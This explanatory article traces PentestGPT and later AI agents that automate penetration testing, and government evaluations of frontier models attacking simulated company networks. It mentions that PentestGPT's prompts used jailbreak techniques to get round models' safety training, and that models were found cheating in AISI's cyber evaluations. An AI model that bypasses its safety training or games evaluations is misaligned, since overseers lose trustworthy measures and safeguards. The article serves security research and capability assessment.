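# Gelei Deng's PentestGPT and the debate over AI hacking tools

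## How the original PentestGPT worked, 2023–2024

PentestGPT is an open-source program that uses a large language model to guide a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. A large language model (below, a model) is an AI system that is trained on text and produces text, code or commands. Gelei Deng and nine coauthors released the program on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2023, posted a preprint about it that August, and presented the final paper at the USENIX Security Symposium, a major academic conference, in August 2024. The original program advised a person, who did the testing. Later systems carry out the attack steps themselves, and people in the field disagree over whether publishing such tools helps defenders or attackers more.

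Deng holds a doctorate in computer science from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where two of the coauthors, Tianwei Zhang and Yang Liu, were Deng's advisers. Deng works on AI safety and security and is particularly interested in using AI to test computer systems by attacking them automatically.

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) divide a penetration test into five phases. In reconnaissance, the tester gathers information about the target. Scanning identifies the services the target runs, and vulnerability assessment looks for flaws in them. Exploitation uses a flaw to get in. Post-exploitation covers what the tester does with that access and the report to the system's owner. They argue that penetration testing had resisted automation because it takes both detailed knowledge of many kinds of flaw and a plan, since a good tester surveys the whole target before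 going deep into any one part.

### The benchmark and the first experiment

The team built a benchmark from 13 machines on HackTheBox and VulnHub, two training platforms that offer deliberately vulnerable computers. Seven of the machines were easy, four medium and two hard. The team divided the process of breaking into the machines into 182 sub-tasks, such as scanning for open ports (the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections) or exploiting a single catalogued type of flaw. Three certified penetration testers attempted the machines independently, and the team adjusted the list of sub-tasks where a machine had more than one valid solution.

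The benchmark's sub-tasks allow partial credit. Earlier benchmarks tended to count only the final break-in, so a system that failed at the last step scored the same as one that never started. But this benchmark could not measure false alarms, because all its machines were vulnerable.

The first experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Bard on these machines. Chatbots of that time could not operate a computer, so a certified tester did it for them. The tester described the target to the model, carried out whatever it proposed, and pasted back the result, repeating this until the machine was compromised or the exchange stalled. Testers were told not to add their own expertise or correct even obvious errors. Their skill still played a small part, because they adapted commands that would have worked in an older version of a tool and relied on their own knowledge to operate graphical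 programs.

Each model tried each machine five times, for a total of 195 trials. In the preprint of *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted a machine or sub-task as completed if at least one of the five trials succeeded. A user making a single attempt should therefore have expected a lower success rate than these scores suggest.

GPT-4 completed 5 of the 13 machines and 95 of the 182 sub-tasks. Bard completed 2 machines and 50 sub-tasks, and GPT-3.5 completed 1 machine and 42 sub-tasks. No model completed a hard machine. All three did well at port scanning, completing 9 of 12 sub-tasks each. Deng and colleagues also list code analysis among the models' strengths, but their data support this less clearly. GPT-4 completed 5 of 18 code analysis sub-tasks, and the other two completed 4 each.

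Lost context was the most common cause of failure, and it was the cause in 74 trials. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a single scanning tool can produce thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. As the exchange grew, the model lost access to early findings. This matters in a penetration test because getting in often depends on combining small discoveries about different services.

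The models also pursued the latest task until they had exhausted it, and seldom went back to other openings. In 55 trials they produced false commands, usually by choosing the right tool but the wrong settings, and sometimes by naming a tool that did not exist. (The causes of failure add up to 285 across the 195 trials, so many trials went wrong in more than one way.) The most frequent unnecessary step was guessing passwords by brute force, which the three models proposed 235 times where the standard solution did not use it.

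### Three modules and a task tree

PentestGPT is a harness, meaning software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a plan. The original version supplied only memory and a plan. It was small, with about 1,900 lines of Python and 740 lines of prompts, and it divided the work among three modules, each using a separate conversation with the model. Its developers modeled this on human testing teams, in which a lead decides what to do next and junior testers carry out single jobs without following the whole operation.

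The reasoning module directs the test and keeps track of it in a task tree, an outline of what the tester has tried, what they found and what remains to be tried. Formally, a task tree is a pair (*N*, *A*). *N* is a set of nodes with a single root, in which every other node has exactly one parent. *A* gives each node a set of attributes, stored as name-value pairs, such as a status of "completed". The model reads and writes the tree as an indented list.

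In each round the module updates the tree with the newest results, then checks the update. A single action should change only the leaves, the lowest-level entries, so if anything higher up has changed, the program treats that as a probable error and sends the tree back to the model for correction. The module then lists the leaves that are still open, selects the one it rates most likely to lead to a successful break-in, and passes it on.

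The generation module receives the chosen sub-task in a new conversation, without the earlier history. It first expands the sub-task into detailed steps that suit the available tools, then turns each step into an exact command or a description of what to click. The team expected that expanding the sub-task first would reduce invented commands.

The parsing module condenses the user's intentions, tool output, raw web pages and source code. The user has to specify which of these four kinds of text they are entering.

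Deng and colleagues illustrate the cycle with Carrier, a medium-difficulty HackTheBox machine. A first scan has found three open ports, and the tree has one open leaf: identify the services behind them. The generation module writes a scanning command, the tester runs it, and the result goes back into the tree, which now looks roughly like this:

- Reconnaissance
  - Find open ports (done)
  - Identify the services on those ports (done)
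- Testing
  - Scan the web service (to do)
  - Check the remote-login service for known vulnerabilities (to do)

The reasoning module picks the web service because web services are usually more vulnerable, and the generation module proposes a standard web scanner. The remote-login service stays on the list, whereas a plain chatbot might well have dropped it after twenty messages about the web server's output.

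The team considered simpler fixes for lost context. A version of GPT-4 with a larger window of 32,000 tokens still could not hold a whole test, and its answers could still lean towards recent text. A searchable database of past results retrieved the wrong items, because many scan results look nearly alike. Some models also refused to write hacking content, so the team's prompts included jailbreak techniques, which are phrasings that get round a model's safety training.

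A person still ran every command. The tester could question the reasoning module without changing the tree, or correct the tree by hand. Deng and colleagues considered this human check vital because the automatic check could miss errors. The original PentestGPT would not be called an agent today, because the term now means a model that runs tools itself, reads the results and chooses its next step.

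How much the user needed to know is less clear. In *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix*, a guide for reviewers who wanted to try the software, Deng (2024) writes that users with no prior expert knowledge can perform a test with it, but also lists proficient knowledge of penetration testing as essential to using it effectively. He also reports that two certified testers using PentestGPT succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on Hackable II, an easily available machine.

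### What the design added

The team ran PentestGPT on the same 13 machines with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, then switched off one module at a time in the GPT-4 version.

| Set-up | Machines completed (of 13) | Sub-tasks completed (of 182) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 42 |
| GPT-4 alone | 5 | 87 or 95 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 50 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 8 | 138 |
| The same, without parsing | 6 | 115 |
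| The same, without generation | 5 | 100 |
| The same, without reasoning | 4 | 74 |

With GPT-4, PentestGPT completed 6 of the 7 easy machines, 2 of the 4 medium ones and neither of the hard ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the failures on the hard machines to the design, which organises a model's existing knowledge of vulnerabilities without adding to it.

The 228.6% improvement reported in the abstract compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 alone (138 sub-tasks against 42), so it includes the difference between the two models as well as the effect of the harness. The team's other figure, 58.6%, compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4 with GPT-4 alone, which makes it the fairer measure of the design.

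The reported gain over GPT-4 alone still needs a correction. It is based on GPT-4 completing 87 sub-tasks, the number in the preprint and in the final paper's bar chart. The final paper's main table gives 95, which reduces the gain to about 45%. The paper contains no explanation of the change. When PentestGPT uses GPT-3.5, its gain over GPT-3.5 alone is 19%, from 42 sub-tasks to 50, so the harness did much more for the stronger model. The PentestGPT website lists different completion rates: 35% for GPT-3.5, 47% for GPT-4 and 80% for PentestGPT. The paper's counts work out to 23% for GPT-3.5, 48% or 52% for GPT-4, depending on the count, and 76% for PentestGPT. Even by the website's rates, the gain over GPT-3.5 would be 128.6%.

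The test that removed one module at a time is better evidence that the task tree helps than any headline percentage. Without the reasoning module, the program completed 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 completed without a harness. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the generation module, whose long, detailed output cluttered the model's context when there was no tree to organize it. Removing the parsing module did the least damage, but their phrase "only a slight drop" understates a fall from 138 sub-tasks to 115.

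The Hackable II machine illustrates the difference. Its file server and web server expose the same files, and an attacker has to notice this to get in. GPT-4 alone found the weakness in the file server but never connected it to the web server. PentestGPT looked at both services first, then went back to the file server and made the connection. Even after the redesign, the program still recommended guessing passwords before it had looked for vulnerabilities, could not interpret images, and had trouble writing working exploit code within a few tries.

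### Live tests and their discrepancies

Practice machines have published solutions, which a model may have seen in training. Deng and colleagues asked the models whether they knew each machine, but this is weak evidence because a model can wrongly answer that it doesn't. They also write that the benchmark consists of machines launched after 2021, beyond the models' training data. In the preprint, they had claimed only that the benchmark included some such machines, and their references date a discussion thread about Carrier, their worked example, to September 2018.

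The test on newer targets therefore matters more. The team chose ten machines from HackTheBox's active list, five easy and five medium, and gave PentestGPT five attempts at each. A single success again counted as a pass.

The final paper gives three different results for this test. The introduction lists 4 of 10 machines solved, the evaluation text lists 5 (four easy and one medium), and the table's bottom line lists 6. The table's rows show only 5 successes, so 5 is the best-supported number. PentestGPT succeeded in 17 of 50 attempts. The team spent $131.50 on model use and reports an average of $21.90 per target, which comes from dividing by the total of 6. The average is $13.15 per machine attempted, or $26.30 per machine solved if 5 were solved.

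The second live test used picoMini, a capture-the-flag competition in which players solve deliberately vulnerable exercises by retrieving a hidden string from each. PentestGPT solved 9 of 21 challenges, two of them in only one of five attempts. The paper's introduction gives the score as 1,500 out of 4,200, while its evaluation section gives 1,400. The points for the solved challenges add up to 1,400, and those for all 21 add up to 5,600. Deng and colleagues rank the result 24th among 248 teams, but the competition took place in 2021, before GPT-4 existed, so the rank compares a later score with the 2021 results.

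These slips do not overturn the broad result that GPT-4, with a task tree and a human operator, could solve most easy machines and some medium ones. But they make the exact figures a poor basis for comparison with later systems. Deng noted in 2024 that ChatGPT no longer offered the version of GPT-4 used in the paper, so nobody could rerun the original comparison there.

### From preprint to award

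The final paper is more modest than the preprint in some places. In the 2023 preprint, Deng and colleagues presented PentestGPT as one component of a planned framework, MALISM, that would let users without security expertise build fully automated testing tools. They also claimed a place among the top 1% of HackTheBox's 670,000 members, and wrote that PentestGPT solved three easy and five medium machines on the live test, which their table contradicted. The 2024 version omits MALISM and the top-1% claim and corrects the sentence about the machines. It adds the picoMini test, success counts for each machine, the admission about exploit code and a paragraph on misuse. The headline percentages stayed the same, even though GPT-4's baseline had changed. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) repeats the older claims of 4 machines solved out of 10 and a top-1% ranking.

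The program attracted interest well before the conference. Star History's *GreyDGL/PentestGPT* ranks it first among trending Python projects on GitHub on May 6, 2023, three months before the preprint. It had about 6,500 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, when the final paper came out, and 16,500 by November 22, 2026. Stars measure interest but are weak evidence of how many people used the program or what they used it for.

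PentestGPT won a Distinguished Artifact Award at USENIX, a prize for the software behind a paper. According to Nanyang Technological University's *USENIX Security 2024 Distinguished Artifact Award* (2024), five of the 142 papers whose software reviewers had validated won the award, and PentestGPT received top marks for availability, reproducibility and impact. The mark for reproducibility seems odd, because Deng warns in the appendix that the full results are hard to reproduce, since the models' answers vary and a person has to carry out the whole test by hand.

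Other researchers also found that PentestGPT depended on its operator. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) tested PentestGPT, chosen as the leading tool of its kind, with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Human involvement remained high despite rules meant to limit bias, and the default prompts suited Llama so badly that it lost track of its tasks. *PentestAgent* (2024), a paper by the developers of a more automated rival, timed both systems on HackTheBox machines using GPT-3.5. PentestGPT took 1,199 seconds to gather information and the rival took 220, a gap the paper attributes to the person in the loop. The old design is still available as a "legacy" mode, with the three conversations and the task tree intact, alongside a newer pipeline that runs on its own, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026).

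## From advising a person to acting alone, 2024–2026

In 2023, the same year PentestGPT appeared, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien connected a model to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine. Their prototype ran each command the model proposed and returned the output, to try to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. Happe and Cito (2025) explain in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* that it handled only a single machine and this one kind of task. PentestGPT covered a whole penetration test, but a person had to run every command.

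Research on such systems then grew quickly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which Deng coauthored, counted 2 papers from 2023 and 37 from 2025. It divides the systems into four phases: models that only advise, single agents with direct access to tools, teams of agents, and agents whose training rewards them for verified successes, such as retrieving a hidden string. PentestGPT is the survey's example of the advisory phase, although the survey's main table lists the program as tool-using. The phases overlap in time, as Happe and Cito's prototype shows.

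### Agents for websites and known flaws

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three experiments with autonomous agents between February and June 2024. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a web browser, a command line, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web attacks. The agent took as few as 85 lines of code to build. The team built test websites with 15 flaws in total and told the agent to hack each site, without naming the flaw. It exploited 11 of the 15 in at least one of five attempts, and succeeded in 42.7% of all attempts. GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exploited none. The GPT-4 agent also examined about 50 real websites that looked old enough to be badly maintained, and found a flaw in one.

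The group's next paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), tested a similar agent on flaws that are public but not yet patched everywhere. Given the published description of each flaw, the agent with GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 (87%) within five attempts, at an estimated $8.80 per success. It could search the web, so published instructions may have helped. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one flaw (7%), although it identified the right flaw in five cases. The agent tended to stay with one type of attack, much like the chatbots in the first PentestGPT experiment.

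The group then tried a team of agents, described in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024). A planner explores the website and decides what to try. A manager assigns the work to six agents, most of them specialists in one type of attack, and passes on what earlier attempts found. The team exploited 42% of 14 flaws within five attempts, about twice the rate of a single GPT-4 agent, and succeeded in 18% of individual attempts. These figures come from a 2025 revision, while *AutoPentest* (2025) quotes the earlier ones, 53% of 15 flaws. When the researchers removed the planner and manager and called the specialists at random, the five-attempt rate fell to about a sixth.

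A zero-day vulnerability is normally one that the software's maker does not know about. The flaws in this test were already in a public catalogue. They were new only to the agents, because GPT-4's training data ended before they were listed and the researchers made sure the agents did not look them up.

None of the three papers cites PentestGPT. The split between planner and specialists resembles PentestGPT's separate modules, but this is not evidence of influence. The second and third papers cite Happe and Cito's 2023 work as an example of AI assisting a person, although its prototype ran its own commands.

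### Systems with a documented link to PentestGPT

Other developers started from PentestGPT or tried to outperform it. *PentestAgent*, which used it as a baseline, assigns the stages of a test to separate agents, looks up documents about the target's software, and checks and debugs its own commands. According to He and colleagues, its success rate was 74.2% on 67 targets. A similar system, VulnBot, links agents for reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation through a graph of tasks. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) reports that it completed up to 69% of tasks. The two rates come from different tests, so they do not show which system is better. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a third system, PenHeal, as a response to PentestGPT's lack of automation.

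PentestGPT's clearest influence is on Cochise, which Happe and Cito built to attack company networks. They state that it combines PentestGPT's task tree with the command loop from their own earlier work. OpenAI's o1 maintains the tree and picks the next task. GPT-4o receives the task with the background it needs, runs commands for up to ten rounds and returns its results. The program then clears GPT-4o's history, so any information needed later has to be saved in the tree.

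Happe and Cito tested Cochise on Game of Active Directory, a public practice version of a company's Windows network with five servers. The program started inside the network, as if an attacker had already got in, with a list of likely usernames and some advice on tools that had caused errors in earlier trials. It took over at least one user account in each of six two-hour runs, and five different accounts in total, even though 35.9% of its commands were invalid. It also found a password by reading files on a shared drive, which conventional scanners do not do. Happe and Cito put the cost at $17.47 per account, an average of the six runs' separate figures. Some runs took over the same accounts, and dividing the total cost of $138.93 by the five different accounts gives $27.79.

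Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the Spanish company Alias Robotics led the work on CAI, short for Cybersecurity AI, with Stefan Rass and Martin Pinzger, among others. All three had coauthored PentestGPT. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) ranks tools on four levels of autonomy. It places PentestGPT at level 2 because it only plans, VulnBot at level 3 because it also scans and exploits, and CAI alone at level 4 because it can also fix weaknesses.

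CAI is an open-source toolkit for building agents with different roles, including defensive ones. The agents run tools and hand tasks to one another, and a person can interrupt them at any point. In one demonstration, CAI broke into Hackable II, a practice machine from the PentestGPT experiments.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI was 11 times faster overall and 156 times cheaper than the best human participants on 54 capture-the-flag exercises. But the speed advantage came from the very easy exercises, where CAI was 799 times faster, and the medium ones, where it was 11 times faster. At the easy, hard and hardest levels it was slower than the humans. The very easy exercises make up two-thirds of the human time in the comparison, so the overall ratio is a poor guide to CAI's speed on difficult work. The team also selected the best combination of model and agent design for each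 exercise. They call fully autonomous systems "premature" and found that human intervention at key points improved CAI's results.

### What better models changed

Deng and three of his co-authors from the original paper later tested whether these designs still mattered. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 systems from 2023 to 2025. Ten met the study's criteria, which excluded commercial products without published details and programs that only detect flaws. The researchers tested five of the ten on 104 web challenges, the 13 machines from the original PentestGPT benchmark, and the same practice network that Happe and Cito used. The table gives each system's best result from three trials, first with GPT-4o and then with GPT-5.

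| System | Web challenges solved | Machines (of 13) | Network hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27%, then 42% | 5, then 7 | 0, then 1 |
| AutoPT (a single agent) | 28%, then 40% | 4, then 7 | 0, then 1 |
| PentestAgent | 34%, then 49% | 6, then 7 | 0, then 1 |
| VulnBot | 39%, then 45% | 6, then 8 | 0, then 1 |
| Cochise | 34%, then 43% | 4, then 4 | 1, then 2 |

PentestGPT completed 5 machines with GPT-4o, fewer than the 8 it completed in the 2024 paper, where it had five attempts at each and a certified tester ran its commands. Deng and colleagues do not say who ran the commands in the GPT-4o test.

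With the better model, the gap between the best and worst systems on the web challenges narrowed from 12 percentage points to 9. Deng and colleagues conclude that the older designs mostly made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. They say the same of PentestGPT's own parsing module, because newer models can process far more text.

The narrowing is less consistent than the paper suggests. It says the systems ended up within one machine of each other on the 13 machines, but this leaves out Cochise, which stayed at 4. With models from late 2025, four of the older systems still differed by 8 to 11 points on the web challenges. Another result supports the paper's conclusion better. GPT-5.2 with little more than a command line solved 54% of the web challenges, while the original PentestGPT running on the same model solved 53%.

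Two of the researchers classified 200 failed attempts, 40 from each system, to find out what still went wrong. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or some knowledge, wrote a faulty command, or misread the output. Giving PentestGPT better tool documentation raised its score on the web challenges from 27% to 38%, which suggests that ordinary engineering can fix many of these failures.

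The other 58% were failures of planning and memory. Agents lost passwords they had found earlier, committed to one line of attack too soon, kept exploring without ever attacking, or completed single steps without connecting them. Such failures made up 79% of the total on the practice network, where an attack takes five to ten steps. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) likewise found that agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, struggled to keep long plans coherent.

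Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to one cause, the agents' inability to judge how hard a task is while working on it. An agent that cannot tell whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30 has no good reason to leave it. They report that adding difficulty estimates cut the planning failure rate from 58% to 27%, but they do not describe that experiment in any detail.

### How version 2 chooses its next step

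PentestGPT v2 is a single agent with a tool layer, an external memory and a planner. The tool layer connects it to 38 security tools, checks each command's settings before running it, and converts the output into a standard form. This layer also includes a searchable library of tool manuals and known flaws, from which the team excluded published solutions to practice machines. The memory stores the computers, services, passwords and weaknesses the agent has found, and gives the model only what it needs for the current step. The planner keeps a tree of possible attacks. In the original program, the model rewrote the task tree as text. In v2, ordinary code maintains the tree so that the model cannot corrupt it by accident.

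For each branch of the tree, the planner calculates a Task Difficulty Index (TDI):

TDI = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

All four quantities run from 0 to 1, and a higher index means a harder branch.

- *H* is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled against the other active branches. In a pilot study the estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the branches fairly well, so the formula uses only their relative size.
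- *E* is the average strength of the evidence along the branch. A guess scores 0.3, a plausible weakness 0.5, a confirmed weakness 0.8, and verified access 1.
- *C* is the share of the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, that is already full.
- *S* is the success rate on the branch so far, smoothed so that one early failure does not reduce it to zero.

Above 0.6, the agent goes back to reconnaissance. Below 0.3, it attacks. In between, the model sees the four values and decides for itself.

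In one example from the paper, a branch has four pieces of evidence that score 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, so *E* is 0.475. Suppose the estimated distance *H* is 0.5, the context load *C* is 0.3 and the success rate *S* is 0.5. The index is then 0.15 + 0.1575 + 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.4675, and the model chooses what to do. If several attacks then fail, *H* might rise to 0.9, *C* to 0.5, and *S* might drop to 0.2. The evidence has not changed, but the index is now 0.27 + 0.1575 + 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.6875, which sends the agent back to reconnaissance.

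The planner abandons a branch if the index stays above 0.8 after three attempts, and reconsiders it if new passwords turn up. That threshold is hard to reach. Even with the weakest evidence, the longest estimate and no successes, the index passes 0.8 only when the context window is more than 45% full, but the memory system starts condensing text as the window approaches 40%. Yet the team reports that v2 abandoned an average of 4.2 branches per machine.

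The index also affects which branch the planner works on next. The planner scores each branch as

*P* + √2 · √(ln *N* / *n*) − 0.5 · TDI

and picks a high-scoring one. *P* is the branch's estimated chance of success, which rises and falls with results. *N* is the number of actions so far in the whole test and *n* the number on this branch, so the middle term favours branches the agent has neglected. When the team tuned the system on 30 recorded tests, it completed 73.8% of sub-tasks with these settings and 68.4% without the difficulty penalty. Equal weights in the index gave 71.2%, so the exact weights matter little.

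### Results and their limits

With Claude Opus 4.5, v2 solved up to 91% of the web challenges, compared with 61% for the best older system on any model. It also took over 12 of the 13 original machines and 4 of the 5 hosts in the practice network, while the older systems took over at most 9 machines and 2 hosts. The 91% is the best of three trials, which averaged 89%, although a table caption in the paper calls such figures means.

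On Falafel, one of the two hard machines the original PentestGPT could not break into, the program failed 47 times to crack a password and never changed its approach. Version 2 met the same obstacle and found another way to log in. On average, it tried 5.1 steps before switching approaches, compared with 12.4 for the original.

To measure what each part contributed, Deng and colleagues added the parts one at a time to GPT-5.2.

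| Set-up | Web challenges solved | Machines (of 13) | Network hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line and simple prompts | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With the planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With the memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer helped most with the short web challenges and not at all on the network, which fits the team's account of the two kinds of failure. In the main comparison, the older systems kept their own connections to tools, so v2's 30-point lead over the best of them reflects better tools as well as better planning. The 17 points that the planner and memory added on the web challenges are a fairer measure of the planning ideas.

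The median cost with GPT-5.2 was $0.18 for a web challenge, $4.20 for a machine and $28.50 for the network, which took about three hours. At those rates, all 10,620 runs would have cost about $9,200, but the team estimates $2,760. Cheaper models and settings may explain some of the difference.

The models may again have memorized published solutions to the 13 old machines. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that better planning should carry over to new targets. A study described by He and colleagues found 71 cases in which agents recalled an answer from training instead of solving the challenge. Excluding those cases lowered the average success rate by 29%. The practice network is also public, but Happe and Cito looked for signs that their models had memorized it and found none.

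A live competition is therefore the most valuable test. Deng and colleagues entered v2 in a HackTheBox season that ran from May to August 2025, with 13 new machines whose solutions were not yet public. It completed 10: all four easy machines, all four medium ones and two of the three hard ones. It completed neither of the two in the hardest category. The team reports that it ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants.

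The paper attributes this result to v2 running on Claude Opus 4.1, but Anthropic released that model on August 5, 2025, in the last month of the season, so v2 cannot have used it from the start. The team may have begun with an earlier model or attempted most of the machines late; the paper does not specify which. Solutions become public once a season ends, so any attempts made after that would lose the test's main advantage.

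PlayerTwo, the one original machine that v2 failed to take over, uses a custom protocol with no public documentation. After three failed attempts, the planner abandoned the right line of attack. The index cannot distinguish a task that is merely difficult from one that requires a new idea, because both produce repeated failures and long estimates.

Deng and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous penetration testing "remains distant" and name three barriers. Models struggle to invent attacks that nobody has documented, cannot reliably tell a real weakness from a decoy planted by defenders, and cannot sustain a plan over the weeks that a real test may last. The team calls these barriers "irreducible", meaning that better tools, more documents or better prompts would not reduce them. But only the first showed up in their experiments, since none of the benchmarks had active defenders or lasted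 for weeks. They also acknowledge that future models may solve some of the problems they now class as hard.

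## How much AI helps attackers, 2025–2026

Deng and most other researchers score their systems by how many machines an agent can break into or how many exercises it can solve. These scores measure capability, which is what an agent can do in a test. They don't measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with other available means, such as conventional scanners, published exploit code or a hired expert.

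Measuring how much AI helps attackers, known as uplift, requires comparing people working with and without it, and none of the government and company tests below did this. If one of ten novices breaks into a practice network without AI, and four of ten similar novices break in with an AI's help, the uplift is 30 percentage points. The agent's own score on that network, even if it were 100%, would not show this, because the novices might not know how to set the agent up, or the model might refuse to help them. Experts who would have got in anyway might only save time. High capability is still a reason for concern, since a model that can finish an attack alone can give more help to someone who lacks the skills to do it.

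### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after their release, built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The AI agent starts with access to the network.

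Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it first succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later put the figure at 3 of 10. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10. With ten attempts each, gaps of this size could be due to chance. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary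 office network, so its failure was weak evidence about attacks on industrial equipment.

Neither network had security staff or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

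AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network that represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and published the results on December 1, 2026. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

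| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2, later 3, of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated controls, no security staff |
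| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Automated controls, no security staff |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated controls, no security staff |

A technical fault ended a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headline figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from the fastest run.

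Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's limits. A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started inside the network, as in The Last Ones, so neither network shows whether a model can get in from outside. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so a model has less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.

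Some news coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy. As Thesis9 points out, this compares the time it takes to build a test with the time it takes to pass it. Measuring uplift would require comparing how long human attackers take on the same network with and without a model.

Shorter tasks give a better idea of the rate of progress. AISI estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length models could handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or roughly sixfold growth per year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or a little under threefold growth per year.

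Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, but AISI can no longer measure well by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill being tested.

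### Whether planning is still the obstacle

In their February 2026 paper on PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues argued that planning failures persist as models improve. The AISI results have made much of that argument out of date. Within about three months of the paper, two models completed 32 connected steps, which an agent with the planning failures Deng and colleagues recorded would be unlikely to do.

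Zero Energy also weakens Deng and colleagues' claim that models struggle to invent undocumented attacks. Thesis9 quotes AISI, which described the Astra models' work as "original and experimental security research". The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its simulations before. Deng and colleagues had allowed that future models might solve some of these problems, but the later results make their conclusion that full autonomy "remains distant" look much too cautious.

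*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that Cochise, a network-attack program that borrowed PentestGPT's task tree, improved its results by a factor of 16 to 25 with models from around November 2025 onwards. Happe and Cito developed Cochise, so they know the program well, but a multiple can look large simply because the starting rate was low. The improvement is also hard to reconcile with the v2 paper, in which none of the older systems, including Cochise, took over more than two of the practice network's five servers. The two teams may have counted different things, since the original Cochise experiment counted user accounts and the v2 paper counted servers.

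However, AISI says its shorter tasks understate what models can do because they use only a simple harness and tightly limit the text a model may process, so a better harness would still help. Models were also still making progress on The Last Ones when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so some of what looks like poor planning in a short test may be a lack of time.

AISI also cannot always tell why a model stops. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says such a stall could come from too little hacking skill for a particular step or from an inability to sustain a long plan. Distinguishing these causes requires a close reading of the failed attempts, as in the v2 paper, because step counts alone are not enough.

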